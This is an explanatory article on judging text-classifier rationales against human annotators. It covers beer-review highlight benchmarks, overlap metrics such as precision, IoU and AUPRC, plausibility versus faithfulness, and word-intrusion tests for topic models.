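# Judging model rationales against human annotators: highlighted words, intruder tests and agreement

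## What a model rationale is and what people are asked to judge

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label or a score to a piece of writing, such as a star rating to a review. A model rationale is the set of words in the text that the classifier marks as the reason for its output. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, began building models with rationales because neural networks produce answers without a readable explanation. Much of the later work builds on *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), in which a rationale must consist of short, coherent phrases that are enough on their own to produce nearly the same prediction as the full text.

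Papers use different terms for model rationales. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses the term "highlight explanations" and separates them from free-text explanations, which can contain words that are not in the input, and from chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a language model generates before its answer. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) uses "rationale extraction" for models trained to output a rationale along with the prediction, as opposed to methods that score the words afterwards for an already trained classifier. This difference matters less for human evaluation, which only needs a set of marked words, than it does for building models.

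Many of these studies use beer reviews from the website BeerAdvocate. Users describe a beer in free text, give it an overall rating, and separately rate its look, smell, taste and feel in the mouth. Each of these four qualities is called an aspect. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012) collected about 1.6 million of these reviews in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*. Later papers mostly call the look "appearance" and the feel "palate".

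*Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents* (Antognini, Musat and Faltings, 2019) includes a beer review in which the model highlights different words for each aspect. For appearance, it highlights the passage with the "pale straw colour" and the "soapy white head"; for smell, the passage about apricot and peach; for taste, the part about lychee and passionfruit; and for palate, the part about the low carbonation and sticky body.

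### How the Multi-Target Masker picks its words

The Multi-Target Masker produces these highlights. Its first component, the masker, is a recurrent neural network, which processes a text word by word and carries information from one word to the next. For each word, it outputs one probability per aspect and one for "irrelevant", which together sum to 1. With four aspects, it outputs five probabilities per word.

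Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the probabilities for "carbonation" are 0.70 for palate, 0.15 for appearance, 0.05 for taste, 0.02 for smell and 0.08 for irrelevant. The word is assigned only to the palate rationale because palate is the most probable option. For "party", the most probable option should be irrelevant, which leaves the word unmarked. The masker divides a fixed amount among these options for each word, whereas attention, an older technique that the paper uses for comparison, divides a fixed amount of importance among all the words of the text.

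The model also uses these probabilities to predict the ratings. It stores each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. For each aspect, it makes a copy of the review and multiplies every word's embedding by that word's probability for the aspect. For example, the embedding of "carbonation" is multiplied by 0.70 in the palate copy and by 0.15 in the appearance copy. An encoder then condenses each copy, and a classifier uses the result to predict whether the rating for that aspect is positive (three stars or more) or negative.

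Nobody shows the model which words to mark. It trains on the star ratings alone, and Antognini (2022), in *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems*, notes that neither the beer reviews nor the hotel reviews in the study come with annotated rationales. But if training only minimises the prediction error, the model tends to focus on certain words and the highlights become meaningless. Antognini and colleagues therefore add two penalties to the quantity that training minimises:

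loss = prediction error + λ_sel × selection penalty + λ_cont × continuity penalty

The selection penalty pushes the average probability that a word is relevant to any aspect towards a preset value, 15 percent for beer. The continuity penalty grows when neighbouring words have different probabilities, so it favours long unbroken stretches. The weights λ_sel and λ_cont set how much each penalty counts. In the birthday-party review, the masker's highlights switch from one aspect to another three times, the minimum for four aspects. An attention model without the penalties switches 56 times. So the highlights look like neat phrases partly by design, and this may well influence how sensible a reader finds them.

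The masker also differs from the model of Lei and colleagues, which makes a yes-or-no choice for every word and explains one aspect at a time, so four aspects require four models. Antognini and colleagues wanted probabilities because words can be ambiguous. In their example from a hotel review, "The room was large, clean, and close to the beach", the word "room" bears on the room itself, cleanliness and location. The probabilities can represent this ambiguity, but the final highlight loses it because it uses only the largest probability for each word.

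The study by Antognini and colleagues is a good running example because they ran all the common checks on one model. They measured the masker's precision against human labels, computed an automatic coherence score for the words it highlights most, and had two annotators look for words that did not belong.

### What annotators are asked for

An annotator is a person who reads items and records a judgement on each one. A study's panel is the group of annotators whose judgements it uses. Panels differ a lot. For example, McAuley and colleagues first paid online workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label beer reviews, then recruited two people who could answer some simple questions about beer. Studies use panels to collect labels, judgements on word lists, and repeated judgements of the same items.

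Researchers can compare the highlights with labels from human annotators. McAuley and colleagues print a six-sentence review of a beer named "Partridge in a Pear Tree". The sentence about the dark brown colour and tan head gets the label "look", the one about aroma gets "smell", and "Medium thick body with low carbonation" gets "feel". Two sentences are labelled as taste and the last as overall impression. The annotators see no model output while labelling, so the labels can be reused for any number of models. Lei and colleagues and the masker study both used labels from 2012.

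These annotators say what a sentence is about, not which words justify four and a half stars. A sentence can discuss the smell without giving any reason for the smell rating. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets, comes closer to capturing reasons, because its annotators marked the snippets that support an answer. The instructions still matter, since some datasets include only enough evidence to support the answer, while others include all of it. If an annotator stops after one good reason and the model highlights a different good one, the model looks wrong.

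*Comparing Without Saying* (2026) describes a new dataset of beer reviews that still uses sentence labels for aspects. Two annotators per item mark which of the four aspects each sentence mentions, so one sentence can count for both taste and palate. McAuley and colleagues allowed only one aspect per sentence.

Judgements on word lists concern top words, the highest-ranked words for an aspect (or for a topic, in models that sort documents by subject). Lists usually have five or ten words. Antognini and colleagues start from P(w|a), the probability of word w among the words that the model highlights for aspect a. A ranking by this number alone is useless: since the highlights are whole stretches of text, "a" and "it" come out on top. So they subtract each word's average over all the aspects:

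score(w, a) = P(w|a) − average of P(w|a′) over all aspects a′

If "it" makes up 5 percent of the highlighted words for each of the four aspects, its average is also 5 percent, and subtracting that average leaves a score of zero. If "creamy" makes up 2 percent for palate and nothing for the other aspects, its average is 0.5 percent and its palate score is 1.5 percent, so "creamy" now ranks above "it" for palate. On the full beer dataset, the masker's top ten words for palate are carbonation, medium, mouthfeel, body, smooth, bodied, drinkability, creamy, light and overall.

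In a word-marking test, an annotator gets a list like this one with the name of the aspect and marks the words that do not fit. For palate, for example, the annotator decides whether "drinkability" describes how a beer feels in the mouth. In a hidden-intruder test, researchers add one word that does not belong and see whether people find it. Both tests assess the words a model tends to highlight across a whole collection of reviews, so a model could have a list for palate in which every word fits and still highlight the wrong sentence in a particular review.

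Repeated judgements come from two or more annotators who judge the same items independently. They are evidence about the annotators and the question, and only indirectly about the model. If two careful people label the same sentences differently, a model's match with either of them means less. McAuley and colleagues had both of their beer experts label the same 1,000 reviews, which took about 40 hours, so the experts' labels could be compared. Antognini and colleagues also used two annotators for the top words but give no figure for their agreement.

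### Plausibility and faithfulness

A highlight can look right to a person and still misrepresent how the model made its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its prediction.

In beer reviews, a highlight could match human labels without showing which words the model used. People who like a beer's taste tend to like its smell as well, and in the data of Antognini and colleagues the ratings of different aspects have an average correlation of 71.8 percent. A model could therefore predict the smell rating fairly well from words about taste. An accurate highlight would then mark the taste words and score badly against human labels for smell, while a highlight on the smell words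 would score well but misidentify what the model used.

All tests that rely on human judgements like these, and all automatic scores that stand in for them, measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg give two reasons. First, people cannot judge whether an explanation is true to the model, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Second, human labels record what a person thinks the model should have used, whereas an explanation must also account for the model's wrong answers. DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with the human rationales in their own benchmark does not establish that the model relied on those words. To study reliance, researchers delete or isolate the highlighted words and measure how the model's output changes, which requires no annotators.

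Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The judge mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning and may rely on it when sentencing the defendant.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating built-in interpretability as a claim until someone has tested it. Some researchers hold that rationale models are faithful by design, and Antognini writes that the unselected words in such models are guaranteed not to contribute to the prediction. This is convincing for a model that deletes every unselected word before it predicts, but less so for the masker, at least going by the paper's equations. In those equations, "carbonation", with a probability of 0.15 for appearance, still enters the appearance prediction even though it is not part of the appearance highlight.

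The meaning of "plausibility" has shifted a little. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the alignment between model rationales and human ones. Sun calls agreement with human highlights a common proxy for plausibility, which seems the better description because a highlight may convince readers who would never have drawn it themselves.

### Hard and soft labels

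When several annotators judge the same item, researchers can keep only the majority choice, called a hard label, or the share of annotators behind each choice, called a soft label. If two of three people label the clause "it finishes sweet and clean" as taste and the third labels it as palate, the hard label is taste and the soft label is 0.67 taste and 0.33 palate.

Highlights allow the same choice, word by word. Muscato and colleagues work with hate speech, where people may agree that a post is offensive and still mark different words as the reason. Their hard rationale keeps the words that pass a threshold of 0.5, and their soft rationale gives each word a graded value. Here is how that could look for the beer clause, with three imaginary annotators marking the words that support the taste rating and the share of annotators as the graded value:

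| Word | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Soft value | In the hard rationale? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| finishes | marked | – | – | 0.33 | no |
| sweet | marked | marked | marked | 1.00 | yes |
| clean | marked | marked | – | 0.67 | yes |

Highlighting "finishes" counts as a model error under the hard rationale, although one annotator in three would have marked the same word. Muscato and colleagues also try a union, which keeps every word that any annotator marked, so "finishes" counts as correct under it.

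Soft labels have themselves become a prediction target. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition with two tasks. In one, systems predict the full distribution of labels for an item, and in the other they predict the label each annotator chose.

When there are only two annotators and they disagree, there is no majority, so a hard label needs an extra rule, such as dropping the item, asking a third person, or accepting a mark from either annotator. A soft label can record the split as 0.5 without such a rule, but the value is the same whether the item was debatable or one annotator made a mistake.

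## Scoring highlighted words against human labels

The easiest way to check a rationale against human judgment is to use labels that people have already made. Researchers count how many of the model's highlighted words fall inside the text that annotators labelled, and turn the count into a score. Nearly all papers on rationale models do this with the beer reviews of McAuley and colleagues, so their scores depend heavily on the quality of those labels.

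### The beer-review labels

Getting good labels took several attempts. The paper's first author, a beer expert, labelled each sentence in 100 beer reviews with one aspect or "ambiguous/irrelevant". Workers on Mechanical Turk then labelled 1,000 reviews (9,245 sentences), but agreed with the authors' labels only about 30 percent of the time. Random guessing among the five labels (the four aspects and the overall impression) would give about 20 percent. So McAuley and colleagues turned to the two beer experts instead.

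The experts' agreement was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, and they agreed about as well with the first author's labels. The paper's version of the formula sets chance agreement at one in five, so a kappa of 0.93 means that the experts chose the same aspect for about 94 percent of the sentences (0.93 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.944). The gap between 30 and 94 percent presumably comes from knowledge of beer, more careful work, or both. Someone who doesn't know that "lace" is the foam left on the glass will struggle to see that a sentence about it describes the beer's look.

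Later papers describe the labels slightly differently. Lei and colleagues count 994 labelled reviews and write that a sentence can have one or several aspect labels, while Antognini and colleagues describe one label per sentence, as in the original paper. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) gives the make-up of the test sets that recent papers use, with one set per aspect:

| Aspect | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Share of words inside the labelled text |
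| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appearance | 923 | 13 | 18.5% |
| Smell | 848 | 29 | 15.6% |
| Palate | 785 | 20 | 12.4% |

Almost all of these reviews are positive. A model could highlight the wrong words in every negative review and lose only about one to three points, so this set barely tests how a model explains a bad rating. The last column is a useful baseline because it is roughly the precision that random highlighting would get.

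### The overlap metrics

DeYoung and colleagues standardised the usual metrics in the ERASER benchmark. They thought that requiring a model's highlights to match a human's exactly was too harsh, so their metrics give credit for partial overlap.

Suppose a 100-word review has one 15-word sentence about the smell. The model highlights 10 words for smell, and 8 of them are in that sentence.

- Precision is the share of highlighted words that lie inside the labelled text: 8/10 = 0.80.
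- Recall is the share of labelled words that the model highlights: 8/15 = 0.53.
- Token F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.64. (A token is a word or piece of a word, as the model splits the text.)
- Intersection over union, or IoU, is the number of words in both the highlight and the label, divided by the number of words in either: 8/(10 + 15 − 8) = 8/17 = 0.47.

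ERASER uses IoU to decide whether a highlighted passage counts as a match. It does if its IoU with any human-labelled passage is above 0.5. An F1 score over these matches then gives the "IoU F1". The highlight in the example misses the threshold and gets no credit at all, even though four out of five highlighted words are right. Here is how some other highlights of the same review would do:

| Highlight | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | IoU | Match? |
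| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 words, 8 inside | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.47 | no |
| 10 words, 9 inside | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.56 | yes |
| 7 words, all inside | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.47 | no |
| The whole review | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.15 | no |
| 10 random words, on average | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | no |

One extra correct word can turn a miss into a match. For a single passage, IoU equals F1/(2 − F1), so the threshold of 0.5 requires an F1 above 0.67. A seven-word highlight can't match a 15-word sentence even if every word is right, because it covers less than half of the sentence. IoU F1 is therefore a bad fit for the beer labels, where models highlight short phrases and people labelled whole sentences. The beer papers discussed below report precision, or precision with recall and token F1.

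Some models give every word a score instead of choosing a fixed set. For these, ERASER uses the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The idea is to keep only the highest-scoring words, compute precision and recall, and repeat with a lower and lower cut-off. In the example review, this could look as follows:

| Words kept | Words inside the sentence | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
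| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 15 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

If we plot precision against recall and join the points with straight lines, the area under the curve (AUPRC) is about 0.80. A model that scores words at random would get about 0.15, the share of words that annotators labelled. The main advantage of AUPRC is that it needs no cut-off, but it measures the quality of a ranking that a reader of the highlights may never see.

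The metrics can disagree badly. Muscato and colleagues, who still used all three in 2026, trained several versions of the same models on hate speech data. One version of the MRP model, trained on the words that a majority of annotators marked, had an IoU F1 of 0.14 and an AUPRC of 0.75. Another version, trained on every word that any annotator marked, had an IoU F1 of 0.50 and an AUPRC of 0.24. Their token F1 scores were almost the same (0.50 and 0.53). Reporting only IoU F1 or only AUPRC could therefore make either version look clearly better. Muscato and colleagues point out that token overlap gives a model no credit for picking a different word that makes the same point.

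DeYoung and colleagues note that recall measures completeness directly only where annotators marked all the evidence. With the beer labels, full recall isn't even desirable. A rationale is supposed to be short, so a model can correctly leave out "with a" from the middle of a sentence and still lose recall.

### Any word in the right sentence counts

The beer labels cover whole sentences, while models highlight words, so Lei and colleagues count a highlighted word as correct if it lies in a sentence about the target aspect. In the palate sentence "Medium thick body with low carbonation", highlighting only "with low" therefore gets a precision of 100 percent, the same as highlighting "thick body".

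A model with high precision has found the right part of the review, but not necessarily the words that express the opinion. "Aspect localisation" would be a more accurate name for what these scores measure.

Scoring against human labels can also miss punctuation tricks. In a rationale model, one component picks words and another predicts the rating from them, and the two can come to rely on a meaningless signal, such as a full stop picked from positive reviews and a comma from negative ones. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* tests how easily this happens. A predictor trained on a random-looking 10 percent of each review reached about 95 percent accuracy on its training data for smell. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58 percent right from the same fragments, so the fragments contained very little real opinion. The paper therefore judges rationales by their overlap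 with human labels and not by prediction accuracy. Overlap exposes the trick only when the punctuation comes from outside the sentences that people labelled, because a full stop inside them counts as a correct word.

A random baseline may also be too easy to beat. Many of the reviews printed in these papers open with the beer's appearance, so a rule that always highlights the opening words might score fairly well on that aspect without any model. Including this rule as a second baseline would help readers interpret a high score.

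### Why highlight length must match

A model can raise its precision by highlighting only the words it is most confident about and its recall by highlighting more. Lei and colleagues therefore tuned their models and the baselines to highlight similar shares of the text. Bastings, Aziz and Titov did the same in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) and found that the methods became more similar as they selected more text.

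The effect of length is large. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* reports results at three lengths for the design of Lei and colleagues, which later papers call RNP. These are the scores for appearance, in percent, with a rough upper limit on F1 that follows from the lengths alone:

| Share of words highlighted | Precision | Recall | F1 | Highest possible F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
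| 10.1 | 69.3 | 37.6 | 48.8 | 71 |
| 19.8 | 69.8 | 74.6 | 72.1 | 97 |
| 30.4 | 52.9 | 86.7 | 65.7 | 76 |

The labelled text makes up 18.5 percent of the words. A model that highlights 10 percent of the words can't cover much more than half of the labelled text, and one that highlights 30 percent must include many words outside it. Increasing the highlighted share from 10 to 20 percent raises F1 by 23 points, while the paper's own method improves on RNP by at most 9 points in the reported beer review results. If two papers use different highlight lengths, their scores can easily differ for reasons unrelated to the quality of their models.

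A simple identity helps with reading such results:

precision × share highlighted = recall × share labelled

Both sides equal the number of correctly highlighted words divided by the number of words in the text. If a paper leaves out one of the four numbers, a reader can calculate it from the other three, at least when the paper pools the words of all reviews.

Comparing precision with the share of words that annotators labelled helps catch misreadings. Antognini and colleagues write that their masker keeps a precision above 90 percent while highlighting 25 percent of the document. This would be impossible for a single aspect, because at most 18.5 percent of the words carry the right label. The reported precision makes sense if the 25 percent covers all five categories in that experiment, or about 5 percent each.

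### The masker's precision

Antognini and colleagues compared the Multi-Target Masker with older models on the beer labels. The table gives precision in percent, with the share of highlighted words in brackets:

| Model | Smell | Palate | Appearance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear word-count model* | 21.6 (7) | 24.9 (7) | 38.3 (13) |
| Attention model* | 88.4 (7) | 65.3 (7) | 80.6 (13) |
| Single-aspect model of Lei and colleagues* | 95.1 (7) | 80.2 (7) | 96.3 (14) |
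| Attention, all aspects in one model | 51.3 (7) | 32.9 (7) | 44.9 (14) |
| Sparse attention, all aspects in one model | 87.0 (4) | 42.8 (5) | 74.5 (4) |
| Multi-Target Masker | 96.6 (7) | 81.7 (7) | 96.7 (14) |

The rows with an asterisk come from the 2016 paper by Lei and colleagues, who trained a separate model for each aspect on different data. To weaken the correlation between the aspect ratings, they chose reviews whose target-aspect rating was hard to predict from the other ratings. This left 80,000 to 90,000 "decorrelated" reviews per aspect. The masker was trained on the original data, which kept the correlations and had about 1.6 million reviews before the split into training and test sets.

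The comparison therefore reflects differences in both the model and the training data. It isn't obvious which side the data favored, since the masker had far more reviews but also more confusing ones. Antognini and colleagues report that the older models did much worse when trained on the original data, which supports their claim that the masker copes better with correlated ratings. They also trained the masker on decorrelated reviews, but for that version they report rating predictions and top words, not the precision needed for a like-for-like comparison.

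The masker's precision is higher than the single-aspect model's by 1.5 points each for smell and palate, and by 0.4 for appearance. The paper calls the masker's precision "significantly higher", by 1.13 points on average, but gives no confidence interval or significance test.

Highlighting 7 percent of 994 reviews of about 145 words each yields roughly 10,000 words. If each word were an independent trial, the 95 percent interval for the difference between the two models on smell would be about 1.5 ± 0.6 points, which excludes zero. But the words aren't independent, because the models highlight whole phrases, and a phrase usually lies entirely inside or entirely outside the right sentence. If all the highlighted words in a review were right or wrong together, there would be only 994 trials, and the interval would be about 1.5 ± 1.8 points, which includes zero. The correct width is probably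 between these two. Comparing both models on the same reviews could narrow the interval, and resampling whole reviews would be a good way to compute it.

Neither interval includes the variation between training runs. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) trained RNP five times with different random seeds, which set a model's starting point. RNP's precision for smell averaged 67.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 12.1 points. The models in the masker study may well be more stable, but a lead of 1.5 points from what appears to be one run of each model is weak evidence. The large gaps in the table, such as that between the masker and the joint attention model, are much safer to believe.

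### How well people match each other

A score of 0.64 can be poor or excellent, depending on how well a second person would score. If careful people mark different words, no model can match all of them, so the score of one person against another is the natural upper limit. DeYoung and colleagues report such scores for most of the ERASER datasets. The average token F1 between people is 0.87 for FEVER, in which annotators mark the evidence for or against a claim, 0.80 for film reviews, and 0.62 for BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. A model with an F1 of 0.60 would be close to the human level on BoolQ and far below it on FEVER.

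These ceilings are approximate. The FEVER figure is based on 24 documents. For film reviews and BoolQ, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority vote of a group that included the same annotator, which raises the scores. The film reviews had two annotators, so a majority presumably means that both marked the word. Each annotator would then automatically have marked almost every word in the reference, which is consistent with the reported recall of 0.99 and precision of 0.69. Comparing each annotator only with other people's labels would give a fairer ceiling.

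For the beer reviews, the only guide is the 94 percent agreement between the two experts. If one expert's labels served as the reference for the other's, precision and recall would both be around 94 percent on average. The masker's precision for smell and appearance is higher, but that doesn't make it better than an expert, because the experts had to label every sentence, including the difficult ones, while the masker could pick the easiest 7 or 14 percent of the words. The comparison does suggest that some of the masker's remaining errors may be errors or debatable choices in the labels, so further gains above 96 percent mean little. Researchers would have to ask people to highlight the few words that best support each rating to get a ceiling for the models' actual task.

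### Scores from 2025

Recent papers report recall and F1 as well as precision. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* introduces A2I, which adds an "attacker" to training. The attacker searches each review for words that would flip the prediction, and the predictor learns to treat those words as noise. *Breaking Free from MMI* introduces N2R, which picks words by how strongly the network's internal representation responds to them instead of how much they improve the prediction. The table gives precision / recall / F1 in percent. FR is a 2022 variant of RNP in which both components share an encoder.

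| Model | Share highlighted | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FR with A2I | about 10% | 76.0 / 46.5 / 57.7 | 85.7 / 54.8 / 66.9 | 71.4 / 55.8 / 62.6 |
| FR with A2I | about 20% | 80.0 / 85.6 / 82.7 | 64.2 / 80.0 / 71.2 | 44.2 / 68.2 / 53.7 |
| FR with A2I | about 30% | 61.3 / 95.3 / 74.6 | 41.4 / 82.2 / 55.1 | 31.6 / 73.8 / 44.2 |
| N2R | about 15% | 81.9 / 65.3 / 72.7 | 70.2 / 67.2 / 68.7 | – |
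| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | not fixed | 86.3 / 46.2 / 60.2 | 73.2 / 50.6 / 59.8 | 61.7 / 42.6 / 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two examples | not fixed | 15.4 / 16.0 / 15.7 | 17.9 / 24.2 / 20.6 | 13.0 / 22.2 / 16.4 |

Scores from the newer papers don't belong in one ranking with the older ones, because the newer papers train on positive and negative labels instead of numerical ratings and use different networks and word embeddings. The masker's precision was 96.7 percent for appearance and the best figure here is 86.3, but scores for the same basic design have also dropped. Lei and colleagues reported 96.3 percent for their own model with 14 percent of the words highlighted, while *Breaking Free from MMI* reports 75.0 percent for RNP, which has the same basic design, at almost the same length. The original result was probably not a fluke, since Bastings and colleagues came close to the original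 figures when they rebuilt the model in 2019.

The precision table leaves out the masker's recall, but the identity above gives a rough estimate. Assuming the same shares of labelled words, recall is about 43 percent for smell, 46 for palate and 73 for appearance, with F1 scores of about 60, 59 and 83. These are in the same range as the 2025 scores.

The evidence for A2I shows how much random seeds matter. The A2I paper used one seed for all its text experiments, on the grounds that gains across twelve combinations of dataset and length ruled out chance, and reported that A2I raised RNP's F1 for appearance by 4 to 9 points. *Breaking Free from MMI* ran both methods with five seeds at a length of about 15 percent and found an average of 67.1 with A2I (standard deviation 1.3) and 66.5 without it (standard deviation 2.1). The different length may explain part of the discrepancy, but the averages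 over five seeds are more reliable. In the same comparison, N2R's lead for appearance (72.7 against 67.1) is well outside this variation, but its lead for smell (68.7 against 67.6) is not.

A stronger language model can produce highlights that match human labels less well. When the two papers replaced their small networks with BERT, a larger pretrained model, the F1 scores fell. For appearance, FR with A2I dropped from 57.7 to 33.6 at similar highlight lengths. N2R predicted the appearance rating more accurately with BERT (93.5 percent, up from 82.3), but its F1 fell from 72.7 to 49.9. It also highlighted less text. *Breaking Free from MMI* notes that some methods become very sensitive to their training settings with BERT. The A2I experiments also removed the penalty that keeps highlights in unbroken phrases, which may have reduced their overlap with sentence labels.

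With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama did no better than chance. Its precision was 15.4, 17.9 and 13.0 percent, against 18.5, 15.6 and 12.4 percent for random highlighting. In one printed case, it was asked to explain the appearance rating but quoted praise for the taste, the carbonation and the beer overall. Fine-tuning on the ratings, without any human highlights, fixed most of this. The identity suggests that the fine-tuned model highlighted about 10 percent of the words, so it is fairest to compare it with the first row. It is slightly ahead of that row for appearance and clearly behind for smell and palate. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and its scores don't show how the best current models would do on these labels.

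## Running a hidden-intruder test on topic words

Overlap with sentence labels shows whether a model highlights the right part of a review, but not whether the words it tends to pick belong together. To check that, researchers can hide an unrelated word among the model's top words and see whether people notice it. This hidden-intruder test comes from work on topic models, which are programs that look for themes in a large collection of documents using only which words tend to occur together, without human labels. A topic model describes each theme, or topic, by a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and each document as a mixture of topics.

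Such a topic may mean nothing to a reader. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) noted that most papers measured a model's quality by how well it predicted unseen text. To show that the topics made sense, those papers printed a few word lists or simply asserted it. Chang and colleagues designed the hidden-intruder test, which they call "word intrusion", to measure whether the topics make sense to people.

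### The procedure

Each test item takes four steps:

1. Pick a topic at random and take its five most probable words.
2. Pick an intruder at random from the words that are improbable in this topic but probable in some other topic.
3. Shuffle the six words.
4. Ask people which word does not belong with the others.

In the paper's example, most people quickly pick "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, because the other five are animals. With car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, no word stands out and people mostly guess. So people should find the intruder more often when a topic is more coherent.

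The intruder has to be improbable in the topic because otherwise it might belong there. If the intruder in the animal list were "sheep", people who missed it would have made no mistake. It also has to be probable in another topic because most words in a vocabulary are rare, and people might reject a rare word just for looking odd. They could pick "basidia" out of a list of animals, for example, without considering what the other words have in common.

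Chang and colleagues also removed proper nouns from the documents because early trials had required too much encyclopedic knowledge. They told people to judge words by meaning rather than spelling or grammar.

The score for a topic is the detection rate, the share of people who pick the planted word:

detection rate = (1/S) × Σ 1(iₛ = ω)

Here S is the number of people, iₛ is the word that person s picks, and ω is the planted word. The term 1(iₛ = ω) is 1 if person s picks the planted word and 0 otherwise. If six of eight people pick the planted word, the detection rate is 0.75. Chang and colleagues call this rate "model precision", but it is a different measure from the precision of highlighted words.

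### Better predictions, less coherent topics

Chang and colleagues compared three topic models: probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI); latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which became the standard model; and the correlated topic model (CTM), which allows some topics to occur together more often than others. They trained each model separately on 8,447 New York Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, for a total of 18 trained models. Mechanical Turk workers answered the items in batches of ten, for 7 to 15 cents a batch, with eight workers per item.

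Researchers usually compared such models by predictive likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the words of documents it has not seen. CTM had the highest likelihood in three of the six combinations of corpus and topic number, and in five it gave the best average rank to the words that actually occurred. But its topics did worst in the intruder test, while LDA's did best in most cases. Across the 18 models, those with a higher likelihood tended to have a lower detection rate on both corpora.

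Part of the trend comes from the number of topics. Models with more topics tend to predict better, but their topics are narrower, and Chang and colleagues suggest that people find narrow topics less useful. They also suggest that the test may have put CTM at a disadvantage because its topics are correlated, so the intruder may have come from a topic closely related to the one shown. This would make CTM's items harder even if its topics were just as coherent.

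The trend isn't universal. Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021), in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, trained five models on Facebook posts by US senators. People's answers ranked the models in the same order as predictive likelihood when the test used sets of words, but in a different order when it used single words. We can safely conclude from both studies that likelihood can't replace asking people.

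### The "taxis" topic

One of LDA's New York Times topics had the top words committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis. Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it belonged to the model's topic. At most one worker can have found the planted word, so the detection rate was at most 0.125.

The low score is deserved, because the model had put a word that didn't belong into a political topic. But the detection rate doesn't distinguish this topic from one where the workers scattered their answers because the words made no sense together. If eight people guess at random among six words, the probability that seven or more agree on the same unplanted word is about 1 in 8,000. So the workers weren't guessing, and the topic probably needs only one of its five words removed.

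The wrong words people choose are therefore worth reporting. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) compares the number of items where annotators agreed on the planted word with the number where they agreed on a different word. Morstatter and Liu (2018), in *In Search of Coherence and Consensus*, ask people to pick two words. The first choice should be the intruder, and the second should show whether one of the topic's own words fits poorly. They compute the entropy of the choices among the topic's own five words, which is zero if everyone picks the same word and highest if the choices are evenly spread.

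In Morstatter and Liu's news data, people easily found "cosmonaut" among trading, market, exchange, stock and nyse, and "drew" among language, english, word, greek and century. People's second choices for the intruder were spread out in the stock market topic, while the language topic had an obvious second candidate. So both topics do well in the ordinary test, but only the stock market topic is coherent throughout. Entropy, which measures this spread, is useless by itself because second choices are also spread out when the whole list is nonsense. Morstatter and Liu conclude that a high detection rate is necessary but not sufficient for a good topic.

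### What guessing would achieve

A person who guesses among six words finds the intruder one time in six, or about 17 percent. For a panel, the chance of passing a topic by guessing depends on how many annotators must find the intruder. With two annotators, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (5/6)², or about 31 percent. With eight, the probability that at least four succeed is the sum of C(8, k) × (1/6)ᵏ × (5/6)⁸⁻ᵏ for k from 4 to 8, or about 3 percent, where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of eight.

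Many later studies show five words instead of six, which makes guessing a little easier:

| Result, if everyone guesses | Six words shown | Five words shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person finds the intruder | 17% | 20% |
| At least one of two | 31% | 36% |
| Both of two | 3% | 4% |
| At least three of five | 4% | 6% |
| At least four of eight | 3% | 6% |

"At least one annotator found the intruder" is therefore a very weak result for a panel of two. Even under the four-out-of-eight rule, four or five topics would pass by chance in a 150-topic model if all the topics were meaningless.

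As a check, Morstatter and Liu made some topics by drawing words at random. One consisted of maps, resource, visual, manifestation and seem, with "can" as the planted word. Workers mostly chose "can" or "seem", presumably because these are the only two words that have so little meaning. As a result, this topic scored far better than the other random topics. People who don't know the answer don't choose evenly among the words, so the figures in the table are only a rough guide for a single item.

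Collecting more answers per topic makes it less likely that a topic passes through guessing alone. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies an intruder test with five options to the internal features of a model that predicts protein structures, and counts a feature as interpretable if the detection rate is at least 0.5. With 24 or more trials per feature, guessing reaches that rate less than once in 1,000 times, compared with about once in 18 when eight people answer one item.

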